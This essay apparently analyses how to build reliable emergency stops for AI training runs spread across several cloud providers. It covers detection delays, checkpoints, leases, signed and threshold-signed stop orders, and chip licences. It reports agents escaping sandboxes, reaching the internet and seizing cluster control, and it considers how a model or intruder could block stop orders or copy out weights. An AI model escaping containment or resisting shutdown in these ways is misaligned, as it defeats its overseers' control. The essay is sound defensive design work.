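*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* counts the two and a half hours from the acknowledgement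 instead. By either count, the run lasted around 2 hours and 45 minutes after the first successful query, and roughly nine-tenths of that time came after the alert was acknowledged.

Business Standard also reports that the delay occurred because the failure of the automatic stop caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. A faster alert would have done little to prevent that confusion. If a check one minute later had shown that the run was still active, the reviewer would have known to stop it by hand. If this alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, the run would have ended about 42 minutes after the first query, even with no automatic stop.

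The agent sent at least 20 queries, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, and OpenAI described the incident as much less severe than some earlier ones. So the harm was small, and the delay happened inside one company that could end the run without asking anyone else. Stopping a run on three rented clouds would involve the same human delays, and someone would also have to reach three providers.

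### A budget for the invented job

Suppose a monitor notices that an agent in the hypothetical job has reached the internet. The table uses 12 minutes for detection, which is how long it took in September, and 30 minutes for the decision, the full time OpenAI's rule allows. The other figures are assumptions. Providers A and B have staff on duty who can check the order within a minute. Provider C has to call an engineer at night, which takes 20 minutes. Delivery takes seconds, and execution takes three minutes because the sites save a checkpoint first.

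| Part of the delay, in minutes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Decision | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Authentication | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Delivery | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Execution | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | about 46 | about 46 | about 65 |

The stop latency is about 65 minutes, although five-sixths of the accelerators have stopped after 46. C trains alone for the last 19 minutes and does nearly 3,200 accelerator-hours of work. If C could check orders as fast as the others, the total would drop to 46 minutes, most of it spent on the decision. Making execution instant would save only three minutes in either case.

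The developer could shorten the time budget further by letting a program decide whether to stop the run for a narrow class of alarms. Control Room already accepts stop instructions from OpenAI's monitoring systems. Automating the decision would cause more false stops, however. While all three sites are running, each minute of delay allows another 1,000 accelerator-hours of training, whereas a false stop that leaves all 60,000 accelerators idle for a day wastes 1.44 million. A responder who is unsure may therefore prefer to wait. People would be more willing to order a stop if they had a quick way to recognise a false alarm and let training resume.

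### Saving 14 terabytes

Saving the checkpoint takes up most of the execution time in the budget. At 100 gigabytes per second, saving its 14 terabytes takes 140 seconds, as long as loading them. Storage speed has the largest effect on the save time, which rises to 23 minutes and 20 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second and falls to 14 seconds at one terabyte per second. Each site saves its own copy, so a site with slow storage can become the slowest site even if its staff respond immediately.

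Standard shutdown settings do not allow enough time to save the full 14-terabyte checkpoint. Kubernetes grants 30 seconds by default, enough for a site to write 3 terabytes. Amazon's cloud gives customers two minutes' warning before it takes back its cheap interruptible machines, enough for 12 terabytes. The developer therefore has to arrange in advance for a notice period of about three minutes. The checkpoint also has to reach storage outside the rented machines, because some clouds erase a machine's local disks when the control plane terminates it.

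A hard stop ends the job without saving a checkpoint first. If the job saves at every exchange and the stop comes at a random moment, the average loss is five minutes of work, or 5,000 accelerator-hours. Saving first occupies the 60,000 accelerators for 140 seconds, or about 2,300 accelerator-hours. In computing time alone, saving first is therefore better if the interval between checkpoints is longer than twice the saving time, which is 4 minutes and 40 seconds here.

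Frequent checkpoints keep the cost of a hard stop low enough that it need not influence the decision. At an assumed rental price of three dollars per accelerator-hour, the job costs $180,000 an hour to run, and a hard stop destroys at most $30,000 worth of work. A developer that saved only once every six hours could lose over a million dollars, which would give its staff a stronger reason to hesitate.

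### How fast is fast enough

A stop is fast enough if it ends the run before the run can cause irreversible harm. The time available depends on what the model can access during training.

In pretraining on fixed text, the model takes no outside actions. If something looks wrong, such as a test on a recent checkpoint revealing a dangerous ability, the immediate effect of a delay is more training. The 65 minutes budgeted above are less than 0.05% of a 100-day run. The sites have ample time to save, and staff can check whether the alarm is real. Delay is more serious if someone intends to use or steal the weights, but the extra hour of training is then a minor part of the problem.

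Reinforcement learning with tools leaves much less time for a stop, because ending the run does not undo commands the agents have already issued. In the July incident, according to Willison's timeline, the agents gained administrator control across several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. A stop within the 65-minute budget would probably have prevented most of that spread if the alarm had come at the start, but it would not have prevented the first intrusion.

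For such a run, the provider or the developer can block the test environments' connections to the outside within seconds of a serious alarm, before anyone has decided whether to end the training. The responders can then use their 30 minutes with the dangerous part contained. If the alarm is false, the agents lose some attempts at their tasks and the weights are unharmed. Blocking the connections works only if the network controls hold, and in both July and September the agents got out through gaps in those controls.

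The time available to stop someone from copying the weights out depends on the file size and connection speed. A thief who wants to use the model needs only the low-precision weights, which take up 2 terabytes. The thief could copy them over the fast connections used for training, since each site in the hypothetical job already sends out about a terabyte every 10 minutes.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Weights only, 2 TB | Full checkpoint, 14 TB |
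|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 hours 27 minutes | 31 hours 7 minutes |
| about 13 gigabits per second, as used for training | 20 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 18 minutes 40 seconds |

The connection used for training can transfer all the weights out in 20 minutes. If the alarm sounds after 12 minutes, eight minutes remain to stop the transfer, so a decision that takes 30 minutes comes too late. The delay in September 2026 would have been long enough to transfer the full checkpoint out. Compressing the weights would shorten the transfer time.

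Ending the training programs may not interrupt the theft, because the copy can come from a storage server that has no part in the computation. The responders therefore have to cut the network or revoke access to the files. The developer can gain time beforehand by limiting outgoing traffic. If a site may send data at full speed only to the other two sites, and at most 100 megabits per second to anywhere else, two terabytes take more than 44 hours to leave. The limit has almost no effect on the training run, and it gives responders far more extra time than any faster shutdown switch could. Someone who controls a machine at one of the other sites could still copy the files there over the fast connection, so all three sites need the same limit on traffic to the outside.

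### What automated trading requires

Financial markets have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Trading programs send orders faster than people can follow, often to several exchanges at once, and regulators require some form of emergency control. Since 2018, European Union rules have required an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately at every trading venue it is connected to. This is known as "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, much as a developer needs a list of what belongs to a training run. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

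Trading venues must have their own kill function, which they can use when a member firm is technically unable to cancel its orders. A cloud provider's control plane is a similar backup for an orchestrator. In both cases, another company can still end the activity if the party that started it has lost control of its systems.

The best-known case of a missing stop predates these rules. Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, had installed new order-routing software on seven of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, old code on the eighth began sending orders continuously. Over about 45 minutes the firm made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave this account in its 2013 order against the firm.

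An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

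Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a stop after three minutes, the time it took someone at OpenAI to acknowledge the September alert, might have limited the loss to tens of millions. Knight's technicians also spread the fault while trying to diagnose and repair the live system, which is a reason to end a training run first and look for the cause afterwards.

A stop is easier to confirm in trading than in AI training. A trading firm can count its open orders, and the exchange reports each cancellation within moments. A training run has no such record unless the developer builds one. In both fields, though, a stop can't undo what has already happened. Even if Knight had cancelled its open orders, it would still have held the shares it had already bought and had to sell them at a loss.

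## When a stop reaches only some of the providers

Suppose the developer of the example job orders an emergency stop. Providers A and B end their parts of the run within minutes and confirm it, but provider C does not respond. If C's 10,000 accelerators are still training, the job continues at a sixth of its original speed, and any agents in C's test environments can still issue commands.

### What silence can mean

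If provider C doesn't confirm a stop order, the developer can't tell why from the silence alone. The network may have lost the order, or C may have carried it out and the network lost the reply. C's systems may be overloaded and slow to answer. The site may have lost power, in which case training there has already ended. Someone at C, or a program that has taken over C's systems, may also be ignoring the order. Waiting longer rules out only short delays.

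Two cloud outages show that sites can behave very differently when they stop responding. On 20 October 2026, a data centre in Google's London region lost power. Google Cloud (2026) reports that jobs there on Dataflow, a data-processing service, did not respond to cancellation until the zone came back. The jobs were not computing during that time.

In October 2025, the systems that manage rented machines at Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia failed, while machines that were already running stayed healthy, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025). A server that had lost contact with the management systems had to register again before the state of any machine on it could change. AWS finished re-registering the servers 5 hours and 40 minutes after the trouble began. Termination is a change of state, so a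 stop order sent through those systems could have waited for hours while training continued. AWS mentions some terminations during the event, so the blockage was not total.

*Google Cloud CRITICAL*, a third-party copy of Google's incident reports, records a more direct case, in which some Dataflow users in London could not terminate or cancel their jobs for about six and a half hours. The problem affected 35% of the region's projects. A control plane failure can therefore leave jobs running and users unable to stop them.

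### Two impossibility results

The two generals problem shows that two parties can't be certain of acting together if their messages might be lost. Two generals on separate hills want to attack at the same hour, because either would lose alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes eleven o'clock and the other agrees, but the second general can't be sure of support without knowing that the reply got through. The first general can confirm receiving the reply, but then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Dahlin points out in *CS 439*, a set of university lecture notes, that the problem has no solution even if every message happens to arrive, because there is always a chance that the last one will not.

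To see why, suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest one. The enemy may capture the last messenger. The general who sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even without it. A shorter exchange would therefore have worked, which is a contradiction. Whittaker's *Two Generals and Time Machines* gives a formal proof. For the invented job, this means that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee that the developer and C act at the same moment.

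*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no protocol can guarantee that a group of processes will reach a decision if one of them may crash without notice, even when no messages are lost. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and all those that reach a decision must choose the same value. Every message arrives eventually, but it may take any length of time, and the processes have no synchronised clocks, so they can't distinguish a crashed process from a slow one.

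In the first of the proof's two steps, Fischer and colleagues show that either result is still possible from at least one starting position. The starting positions can be lined up so that each differs from the next in the value of only one process. If every position had a fixed result, a position that leads to 0 would be next to one that leads to 1 somewhere in the line. But if the process whose value differs never takes a step, the others can't distinguish the two positions and must reach the same result from both, so the two results can't both be fixed.

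The other step shows that, from any undecided position, messages can be delayed in a way that leads to another undecided position, even though every message eventually arrives. Repeating such delays forever produces a run of the protocol in which nobody ever decides.

Agreement is still possible in practice despite the theorem. Fischer and colleagues suggest more realistic assumptions about timing, or protocols that finish with probability 1 instead of certainty. Cloud providers have good clocks, and most of their messages arrive within a second. The theorem also does not cover the trivial protocol in which every process always chooses 0. An emergency stop can come close to that protocol, because it is acceptable for any site to be stopped whatever the others are doing.

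### Stopping needs no agreement

Provider A can stop the computation on its own machines through its own control plane, without any information from B or C. Stopping does no harm even if C is still running. Unlike a general in the two generals problem, who loses his army if he attacks alone, a provider that stops alone loses at most a few minutes of work, and the run loses that provider's computing power. A should therefore act on a genuine order at once, without waiting to learn whether the others are ready.

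A joint checkpoint is useful only if all three sites have saved the state of the same round. Databases face the same problem when several machines must either all install a transaction or all discard it. Fischer and colleagues show that every asynchronous protocol for this has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow or unreachable participant can make the rest wait indefinitely. If the stop depended on a joint checkpoint, A and B would keep running for as long as C failed to respond.

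All three sites in the invented job hold the same weights after each exchange, so they can use the weights from the last completed exchange instead of making a new joint checkpoint. Those weights are at most 10 minutes old, or 20 if the stop interrupted an exchange. Each site can also save its own current weights without waiting for the others.

Restarting does require agreement. The sites have to start from the same checkpoint under the same permission, and someone has to confirm that C has not been training its own version in the meantime. But by then A and B are idle, so waiting is safe. Even in the strict model of the 1985 paper, processes can reach agreement if a majority of them are working at the start and none crashes while the protocol runs. People planning a restart can wait until all three sites respond, and try again if one drops out.

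| Action | Does it need the other sites? | What A and B do if C is silent |
|---|---|---|
| End the site's own computation | no | stop at once |
| Save the site's own weights | no | save, within the deadline |
| Declare one new checkpoint for the whole run | yes | fall back on the last completed exchange |
| Restart the run | yes | wait |

### How fault tolerance works against the stop

Fault-tolerance features can keep a training run going after a partial stop, because an orchestrator that treats a deliberate shutdown as a failure will try to recover from it.

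If A, B and C trained synchronously, A's departure would temporarily stall the other two within one step. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, by default waits 10 minutes for a stalled exchange over Nvidia's communication software, then ends the program with an error. In its elastic mode, PyTorch's launcher regroups the remaining machines and restarts the program on them if there are enough. INTELLECT-1's software dropped a silent machine after six seconds. After a partial stop of a synchronous run, the developer therefore has seconds or minutes to reach the remaining sites before training resumes without the missing one.

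In the invented job, C would keep training until the next exchange. Under the original DiLoCo method, it would then wait for A and B. Under the decoupled version, C could continue alone if the run required a minimum of only one participant per merge, as most experiments did.

The developer could make the run easier to stop by raising the minimum number of sites needed for each merge. If every merge needed all three sites, one ordinary breakdown would halt the whole job. With a minimum of two, the job could continue after losing any one site, but a stop that reached A and B would also halt C's training at the end of its round. C would then be paused in memory, not properly stopped, and agents in its test environments might still be active. The rule also depends on the run's own software, so it offers no protection if that software fails.

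Software may also move the work elsewhere. During the London power failure, Dataflow routed new batch jobs away from the failed zone within about a minute. Clusters managed by Kubernetes started extra machines in the two neighbouring zones, though a shortage of spare capacity there held back many of the replacements. A training job set up in the same way could respond to a stop at A and B by requesting 50,000 accelerators at C or at a fourth provider. It would be unlikely to get that many, but it could get some.

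Even revoking credentials can set off a replacement. According to AWS, its data-warehouse service, Redshift, automatically replaces machines whose credentials expire without renewal. During the October 2025 outage, AWS could not start new machines, so the replacement workflows piled up and began to run when launches worked again that afternoon. A stop that ended a run by revoking its credentials could leave a similar queue of replacement requests, ready to start machines hours later.

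Each provider should refuse new machines for the run and cancel requests already in the queue before ending the programs. The developer also has to lower the orchestrator's target for how many programs to run. Kubernetes, for example, continually compares the number of programs running with the number requested, and starts another if someone kills one without lowering the requested number.

### An order that outlasts the outage

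A stop order must still be in effect when an unreachable site comes back online. In the London outage, machines lost power at about 07:00 local time, electricity returned to the halls at 08:20, and the cluster managers began rescheduling jobs at 08:40. If a developer had sent a stop order at 07:30, no machine in the zone could have received it, and the job could have restarted 70 minutes later. The order therefore has to be stored somewhere that the site checks before it starts any job, such as in the provider's own records, on disk outside the run.

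The developer also has to repeat the order, because it can't know whether C received it. Repeating an order is safe if the second copy has no further effect, as with "End this run and start nothing for it." A command that toggles the run on and off is unsafe to repeat, because the second copy would restart the training.

Old commands are another danger, as the start of the AWS outage shows. Three independent programs updated the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS systems rely on. Each program checked once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the one in use. One program was unusually delayed, and its old plan replaced a much newer one that another program had installed in the meantime. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

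A delayed "start" command could undo a stop in the same way. The developer can prevent this by numbering its commands. Each site stores the highest number it has received and rejects any command with a lower one. The site has to compare the numbers when it acts, because a check made when the command arrived may be out of date by then.

### Leases

Persistent orders don't stop a site that is cut off and still running. To stop, such a site needs a rule that works without a message. The usual tool is a lease, a permission that expires unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea to keep copies of files consistent across a network. In the paper's example, a workstation gets a 10-second lease on a file and can use its own copy during that time without asking the server. If someone wants to change the file, the server first asks every leaseholder for approval.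 If one is unreachable, the server waits until that lease expires and then makes the change.

The server can proceed without determining why the workstation was silent, because the workstation's right to use the old copy has ended. A lease on computing works the same way. Each site in the hypothetical job may train only while it holds a current lease from whoever has the power to stop the run. To stop C, that party sends the order and also stops renewing C's lease. If the order gets through, C stops promptly. Otherwise, it stops when the lease expires.

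With a lease of 120 seconds, a clock error of at most 1 second and 10 seconds to end the processes, the longest a cut-off site can run after its last renewal is

T = τ + ε + e = 120 + 1 + 10 = 131 seconds

where τ is the lease term, ε the clock error and e the time to end the processes. The 120 seconds have to count from the moment the issuer sends the renewal. If they counted from its arrival, a renewal that spent a minute in transit would add a minute to the limit.

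Gray and Cheriton explain that a slow clock at the holder is dangerous because the holder may go on using a lease after it has expired on the server. A fast clock at the holder only makes the lease end early. They therefore shorten the lease on the holder's side by an allowance for clock error. The two clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as there is a known limit to how far they drift apart while the lease runs.

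With a lease, C would stop within 131 seconds of the decision even if nobody there answered the phone at night, and its total in the earlier time budget would fall from about 65 minutes to about 44. C would not have time to save a full checkpoint before stopping, so it would lose the work done since the last exchange. If renewals normally arrive every 30 seconds, C would have 90 seconds left when it missed the first one, enough to write only 9 of the checkpoint's 14 terabytes at 100 gigabytes per second.

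The timer must run outside the training software, for example in each server's management controller. Otherwise a fault in the run could disable it. Each site must also be able to check that a renewal is genuine. Renewals add very little traffic. One per machine every 30 seconds would come to 250 messages a second for the job's 7,500 machines. Gray and Cheriton found that even 10-second leases raised their file server's total traffic by only 4.5% over leases that never expired.

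### How often a lease would stop the run by mistake

Short leases raise the risk of false stops, since a few lost messages are enough to end healthy training. If the issuer sends a renewal every 30 seconds, a 120-second lease expires after three misses in a row. Suppose that each renewal has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. The chance of losing three in a row is then 0.01³, or one in a million. There are 86,400 renewals in 30 days, so the expected number of false stops is

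86,400 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.09 per site.

That is about one a year at each site, or one every four months across the three-site job. The next table shows the effect of a slightly shorter or longer lease at the same loss rate.

| Misses in a row before expiry | Lease | Longest run after the last renewal | Expected false stops per site in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 seconds | 101 seconds | about 9 |
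| 3 | 120 seconds | 131 seconds | about 0.09 |
| 4 | 150 seconds | 161 seconds | about 0.0009 |

On these figures, an extra 30 seconds reduces false stops a hundredfold, and a lease of two and a half minutes would almost never fail by accident. But the figures depend on losses being independent, and the providers' own records show that they are not.

### When all the renewals fail together

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud failed in every region at once. Shortly before 10:49 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change containing blank fields entered the system that checks whether requests to Google's services are within a customer's limits. According to Google's incident report, as quoted by Willison (2025), the change spread around the world within seconds, and the checking software crashed repeatedly wherever it read the blank fields. Google had rolled out the faulty code region by region, but the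 rollout never exercised the part that failed. According to a copy of the report on the status page of Ventrata, a Google customer, the code also came with a "red-button" for turning that part off.

TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), which reproduces Google's preliminary timeline, puts the end of the incident at 13:49, three hours after it began. A site whose renewals passed through the failing services could have missed 360 in a row. If each renewal had an independent 1% chance of being lost, the chance of that would be 1 in 10⁷²⁰. A lease that expires after four missed renewals would have run out almost as quickly as one that expires after three.

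The machines were largely unharmed. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* notes that, by Google's account, the primary failure did not directly affect existing infrastructure resources. A stop caused by expired leases would therefore have been a false alarm. The developer might not have learned the cause quickly, because Google's public status page was about an hour late.

AWS already uses leases on a large scale, and its October 2025 outage shows how they can fail. A management system holds a lease for each physical server in the affected region and checks on the server every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so they failed when DynamoDB lost its addresses, and the leases expired over the next two and a half hours.

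When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the management system had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out before it could finish them. Each failure added another attempt to the queue until the system made no progress, a condition AWS calls congestive collapse. Engineers had no established procedure for it. They reduced the incoming work, restarted parts of the system to clear its queues, and had all the leases back at 5:28, about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

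Customers' existing machines kept running because when a server's lease expires, AWS only blocks changes to the machines on it and keeps new ones from being added. If AWS had set machines to stop when a lease expired, a fault in one database could have shut down much of the rented capacity in the largest cloud region.

Other outages of this kind have happened since. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 many services in its Oregon region had delays and provisioning failures for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The London power failure disrupted services for just over six hours. It also affected the region's other zones, because customers' workloads moved there all at once and some control systems depended on components in the zone that lost power.

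These reports can't give a reliable rate for any one site, because most of the outages affected a single region. If each site had one long loss of renewals a year, that would add about 0.08 false stops per site in 30 days, as many as the random losses in the earlier calculation. Lengthening the lease by a minute or two would not prevent these extra stops. If all three sites received renewals from one issuer in one cloud, the stops would also tend to affect several of them at once.

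The developer can reduce the danger by keeping renewals away from the systems most likely to fail. In both the June and October 2025 outages, running machines fared much better than the control planes. An issuer outside all three clouds, with a direct connection to a timer at each site, would probably have kept most leases from expiring. It would need a second network route and enough capacity to renew every lease at once after an interruption. Each site should add a random delay before it retries, so that thousands of requests don't arrive together.

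If any one of three issuers can renew a lease alone, an outage at one of them doesn't cause a false stop. But a real stop then has to reach all three, because a single issuer that didn't receive it would keep C training by renewing its lease.

### Operating licences in the chip

A lease that C enforces on its own machines stops C when C is cut off, unless the company, or an intruder who controls its systems, switches off the timer. Chips that run only with valid authorisation are meant to cover that case, because the accelerator itself enforces the limit.

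*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scheme, called offline licensing. A regulator or treaty body gives each chip a limited budget of operations. The chip counts them, and when the budget is gone it shuts down or slows severely until its owner obtains a new licence. Licences can arrive over a network or on a physical medium, so the scheme also works in data centres with no outside connection. Renewal could be automatic in normal times, and the licensing body could pause training by refusing it. The paper mentions Intel's On Demand programme, which turns on processor features remotely, as a precedent.

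Because a licence limits operations rather than time, an idle chip can save its allowance and use it later, perhaps after an emergency stop. The bound also depends on how much computation each licence allows. If the chips at C had licences for a week of full-speed work, C could do up to 1.68 million accelerator-hours after losing contact, as much as the whole job does in 28 hours. Licences this long could support a lasting halt to AI development, but they would expire far too late in an emergency. To match the 120-second lease, the chip would need a reliable clock and a constant connection, so the scheme would no longer work offline.

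Chip licences also involve a trade-off between speed of deployment and security. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that a version in firmware (the built-in software that operates a chip) could be ready within a year and reach existing chips through an update. However, they rate its resistance to tampering as low and warn that someone might forge licences. Purpose-built secure hardware would resist tampering better but needs several years of research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are somewhat more hopeful about one design, a secure processor beside each accelerator that can control which other chips the accelerator communicates with. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

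Small sites would need the same controls as large ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training may let groups of, say, 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, and a developer could split C's part of the invented job into two groups of that size. They are concerned about governments hiding forbidden training, which is a harder problem than a cloud company losing its connection. For a cooperative provider, a timer in the server's management controller is available now and performs most of the same functions.

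### Stop on silence or run on silence

Ordinary cloud services have good reason to keep running when they lose contact with the systems that manage them, because a hospital or a bank may depend on a rented machine. AWS chose to leave machines running when their leases expired, which spared its customers a much worse outage. Nobody depends on a training run from minute to minute. A false stop wastes computing time and delays the model, but the run can resume from its last checkpoint. OpenAI has already chosen to stop on lost contact in Control Room, whose inference engines refuse requests whenever the central service fails.

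An attacker can exploit either rule. If sites stop when renewals no longer arrive, anyone who can block the renewals can halt the run without forging an order. If sites keep running until they receive a stop order, anyone who can block that order can keep the run going, and a model that controls a site's network could do the same. Keeping the run going is much worse than halting it when the run's agents can act on outside systems.

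False stops can also weaken a fail-safe over time, because people turn off safeguards that interrupt their work. During the AWS outage, automatic health checks removed healthy equipment from service when new machines had not yet received their network configuration. Engineers rightly disabled the automatic removal and restored it about four and a half hours later. A training team that had to disable its leases repeatedly might stop restoring them.

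A system can also fail by sending wrong data instead of going silent. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account database if it didn't respond. During the outage, the database responded with wrong data, and the support site shut out legitimate users. A training site should therefore treat an unreadable or invalid renewal as a missing one, so that a faulty issuer stops the run instead of extending it.

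A sensible compromise is to use two leases. A 120-second lease would cover the test environments and their outside connections. When it expired, the site would cut those connections and shut down the agents. A six-hour lease could cover weight updates on fixed text. That is longer than the disruptions in June 2025 and August 2026, and slightly longer than AWS took to recover its server leases. In six hours on its own, C would do 60,000 accelerator-hours of training, about as much as the full job does in one hour. In reinforcement learning with tools, training depends on the agents' attempts, so it would also stop soon after the short lease expired.

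If C's lease has expired, the developer can presume that C has stopped, but only if C's timer worked. The London power failure shows how such automatic devices can fail. Batteries carried the data centre for a few minutes, during which a controller should have started the generators. Staff had disconnected one of the two supply lines for repairs, but the controller's sensors were on the far side of the open breaker and still detected voltage on that line. The controller therefore registered a healthy supply and did nothing. A backup controller ran the same logic and failed in the same way. A generator test less than a week earlier had not revealed the fault. To find a similar fault in a lease timer, the developer would have to withhold renewals, including during maintenance, and check that the machines stop.

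## How a provider knows that a stop command is real

A lease covers the case where no stop order can reach a site. When an order does arrive, someone has to judge whether it is genuine. Suppose provider C receives a message at 3 a.m. telling it to end the hypothetical job. If C's engineer obeys a fake message, machines that rent for $30,000 an hour sit idle, but if the engineer doubts a genuine one, 10,000 accelerators keep training.

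### Four threats

Anyone who wants to hurt the developer can try to forge a stop order. A forgery that idled all three sites for a day would waste about $4.3 million at the rental price assumed earlier. An attacker who wants the run to continue would instead block genuine orders, by cutting the connection or flooding it with traffic. Someone could also record a genuine order and replay it after the developer has restarted the run with permission. The key that authenticates orders could be stolen, or its rightful holder could misuse it.

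The same attacks work against a permission to run, such as a lease renewal or an approval to restart, but the consequences are different.

| Threat | Against a stop order | Against a permission to run | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | a false stop | a dangerous run continues or restarts | digital signature |
| Blocking | the run continues | the run halts | leases and several routes |
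| Replay | a false stop after a proper restart | a stopped site resumes | sequence number or one-time number |
| Stolen or misused key | a false stop | a dangerous run continues or restarts | several key holders |

A forged stop mostly costs money, but a forged permission removes the protection altogether. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) analyses attacks on permissions. It proposes accelerators with thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each of which disables a vital function of the chip unless it has recently received a signed licence. Petrie prefers licences to an "off" message because a message cannot reliably reach a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown location.

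A signature can't prevent blocking, because a blocked order never arrives to be checked. But provider C can trust a signed order whoever delivers it, so provider A can forward its own copy, or a courier can bring one on a memory stick. Petrie suggests using satellite links and physical transport to deliver licences when the network is down.

### What a stop order contains

A digital signature is a number that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed even one character of the message or signed it with a different key.

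Before training begins, the developer gives each provider the public key for stop orders, preferably in person. Each order needs at least five fields.

| Field | Example for the invented job | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | run 4417, registered at A, B and C | an order for one run could stop another |
| Scope | all sites; save for up to 3 minutes, then end everything and bar restart | providers could carry out different kinds of stop |
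| Sequence number | 12 | an attacker could replay an old order |
| Time | 14 March, 03:02:10 UTC | investigators could not reconstruct the delay |
| Issuer | stop key 2 | the provider would not know which public key to use |

The signature covers all five fields, so nobody can change the run identifier or turn a drill into a real stop. The identifier has to lead to an up-to-date inventory of the run's machines at each provider, because an authenticated order is of little use if C's inventory omits half of its machines.

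When an order arrives, C's software verifies the signature with the public key it has on file. It also checks that C hosts the run and that the sequence number is higher than any it has stored. It then writes the order to disk and carries it out. C can do all this without contacting A, B or the developer's network, which an intruder may control. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the same arrangement inside a chip, which holds the licence issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify and can therefore distinguish authentic licences from counterfeits by itself.

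A public key is not a secret, so an intruder at C finds nothing that helps to forge an order to A. But the intruder could replace C's copy of the key and make C reject every genuine order. Petrie would prevent this by wiring the key permanently into the circuit. A provider can get nearly the same protection by storing the key on a write-protected device that its ordinary administrators can't change remotely.

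A stop order should have no expiry date because it has to remain valid through an outage, and a site with a wrong clock must not reject a genuine order as too old. Sites therefore use the sequence number to determine which command is current and keep the timestamp only as a record. If a stop and a restart have the same number, the stop should take precedence.

A permission to restart should expire within, say, an hour, because an old one could be replayed to restart a run that should stay stopped. Because the site requests the permission, it can also have stronger protection against replay. In Petrie's design, each security block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and accepts only a licence signed for that number. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁵. A stop order can't use this method because it has to arrive without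 the site requesting it.

Lease renewals need another separate key. No person can sign a renewal every 30 seconds, so the key has to be kept on a machine that is always online, where it is easier to steal. A provider should therefore let a recorded stop order override any renewal. A thief with the renewal key would then also have to block the stop order to keep a site running.

### Splitting a key among several people

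If only one person can sign a stop order, an attacker only has to steal that person's key to forge one, and nobody can stop the run when that person can't be reached. A threshold signature avoids both problems by dividing the private key among n holders, any k of whom can sign together.

The division relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves open where the line crosses the vertical axis. To let any two of five people recover the secret number 7, the person dividing it chooses a line that crosses the axis at 7, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x. Holder 1 receives f(1) = 10, holder 2 receives f(2) = 13, and so on up to f(5) = 22. Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret by computing 2 × 10 − 1 × 13 = 7, but neither number alone reveals anything useful. For a threshold of four, a cubic curve replaces the line. Real schemes do this arithmetic modulo a large prime,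 typically about 76 digits long.

People who recombined the secret to sign an order would expose it to whichever computer did the sum. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, also known as RFC 9591, specify a way to sign without ever recombining it. In the first round, each participating holder i picks two random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends a coordinator public commitments to them. In the second round, the coordinator sends each holder the order and the full list of commitments. The holder returns

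zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c

where sᵢ is the holder's share of the key, λᵢ is the weight for recombining shares (2 and −1 in the example), c is a number computed from the order, the group's public key and the commitments, and ρᵢ ties the reply to this particular order and set of signers. The coordinator adds up the replies. Since the weighted shares add up to the whole key, the total is a valid signature, although nobody has ever held that key. The provider checks it exactly as if one person had signed.

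The random numbers must be new each time, because reusing them can expose a holder's share. Each holder should also read the order before signing. Connolly and colleagues recommend such checks so that signers do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". Otherwise a compromised coordinator could show one run number on a screen and send another for signature.

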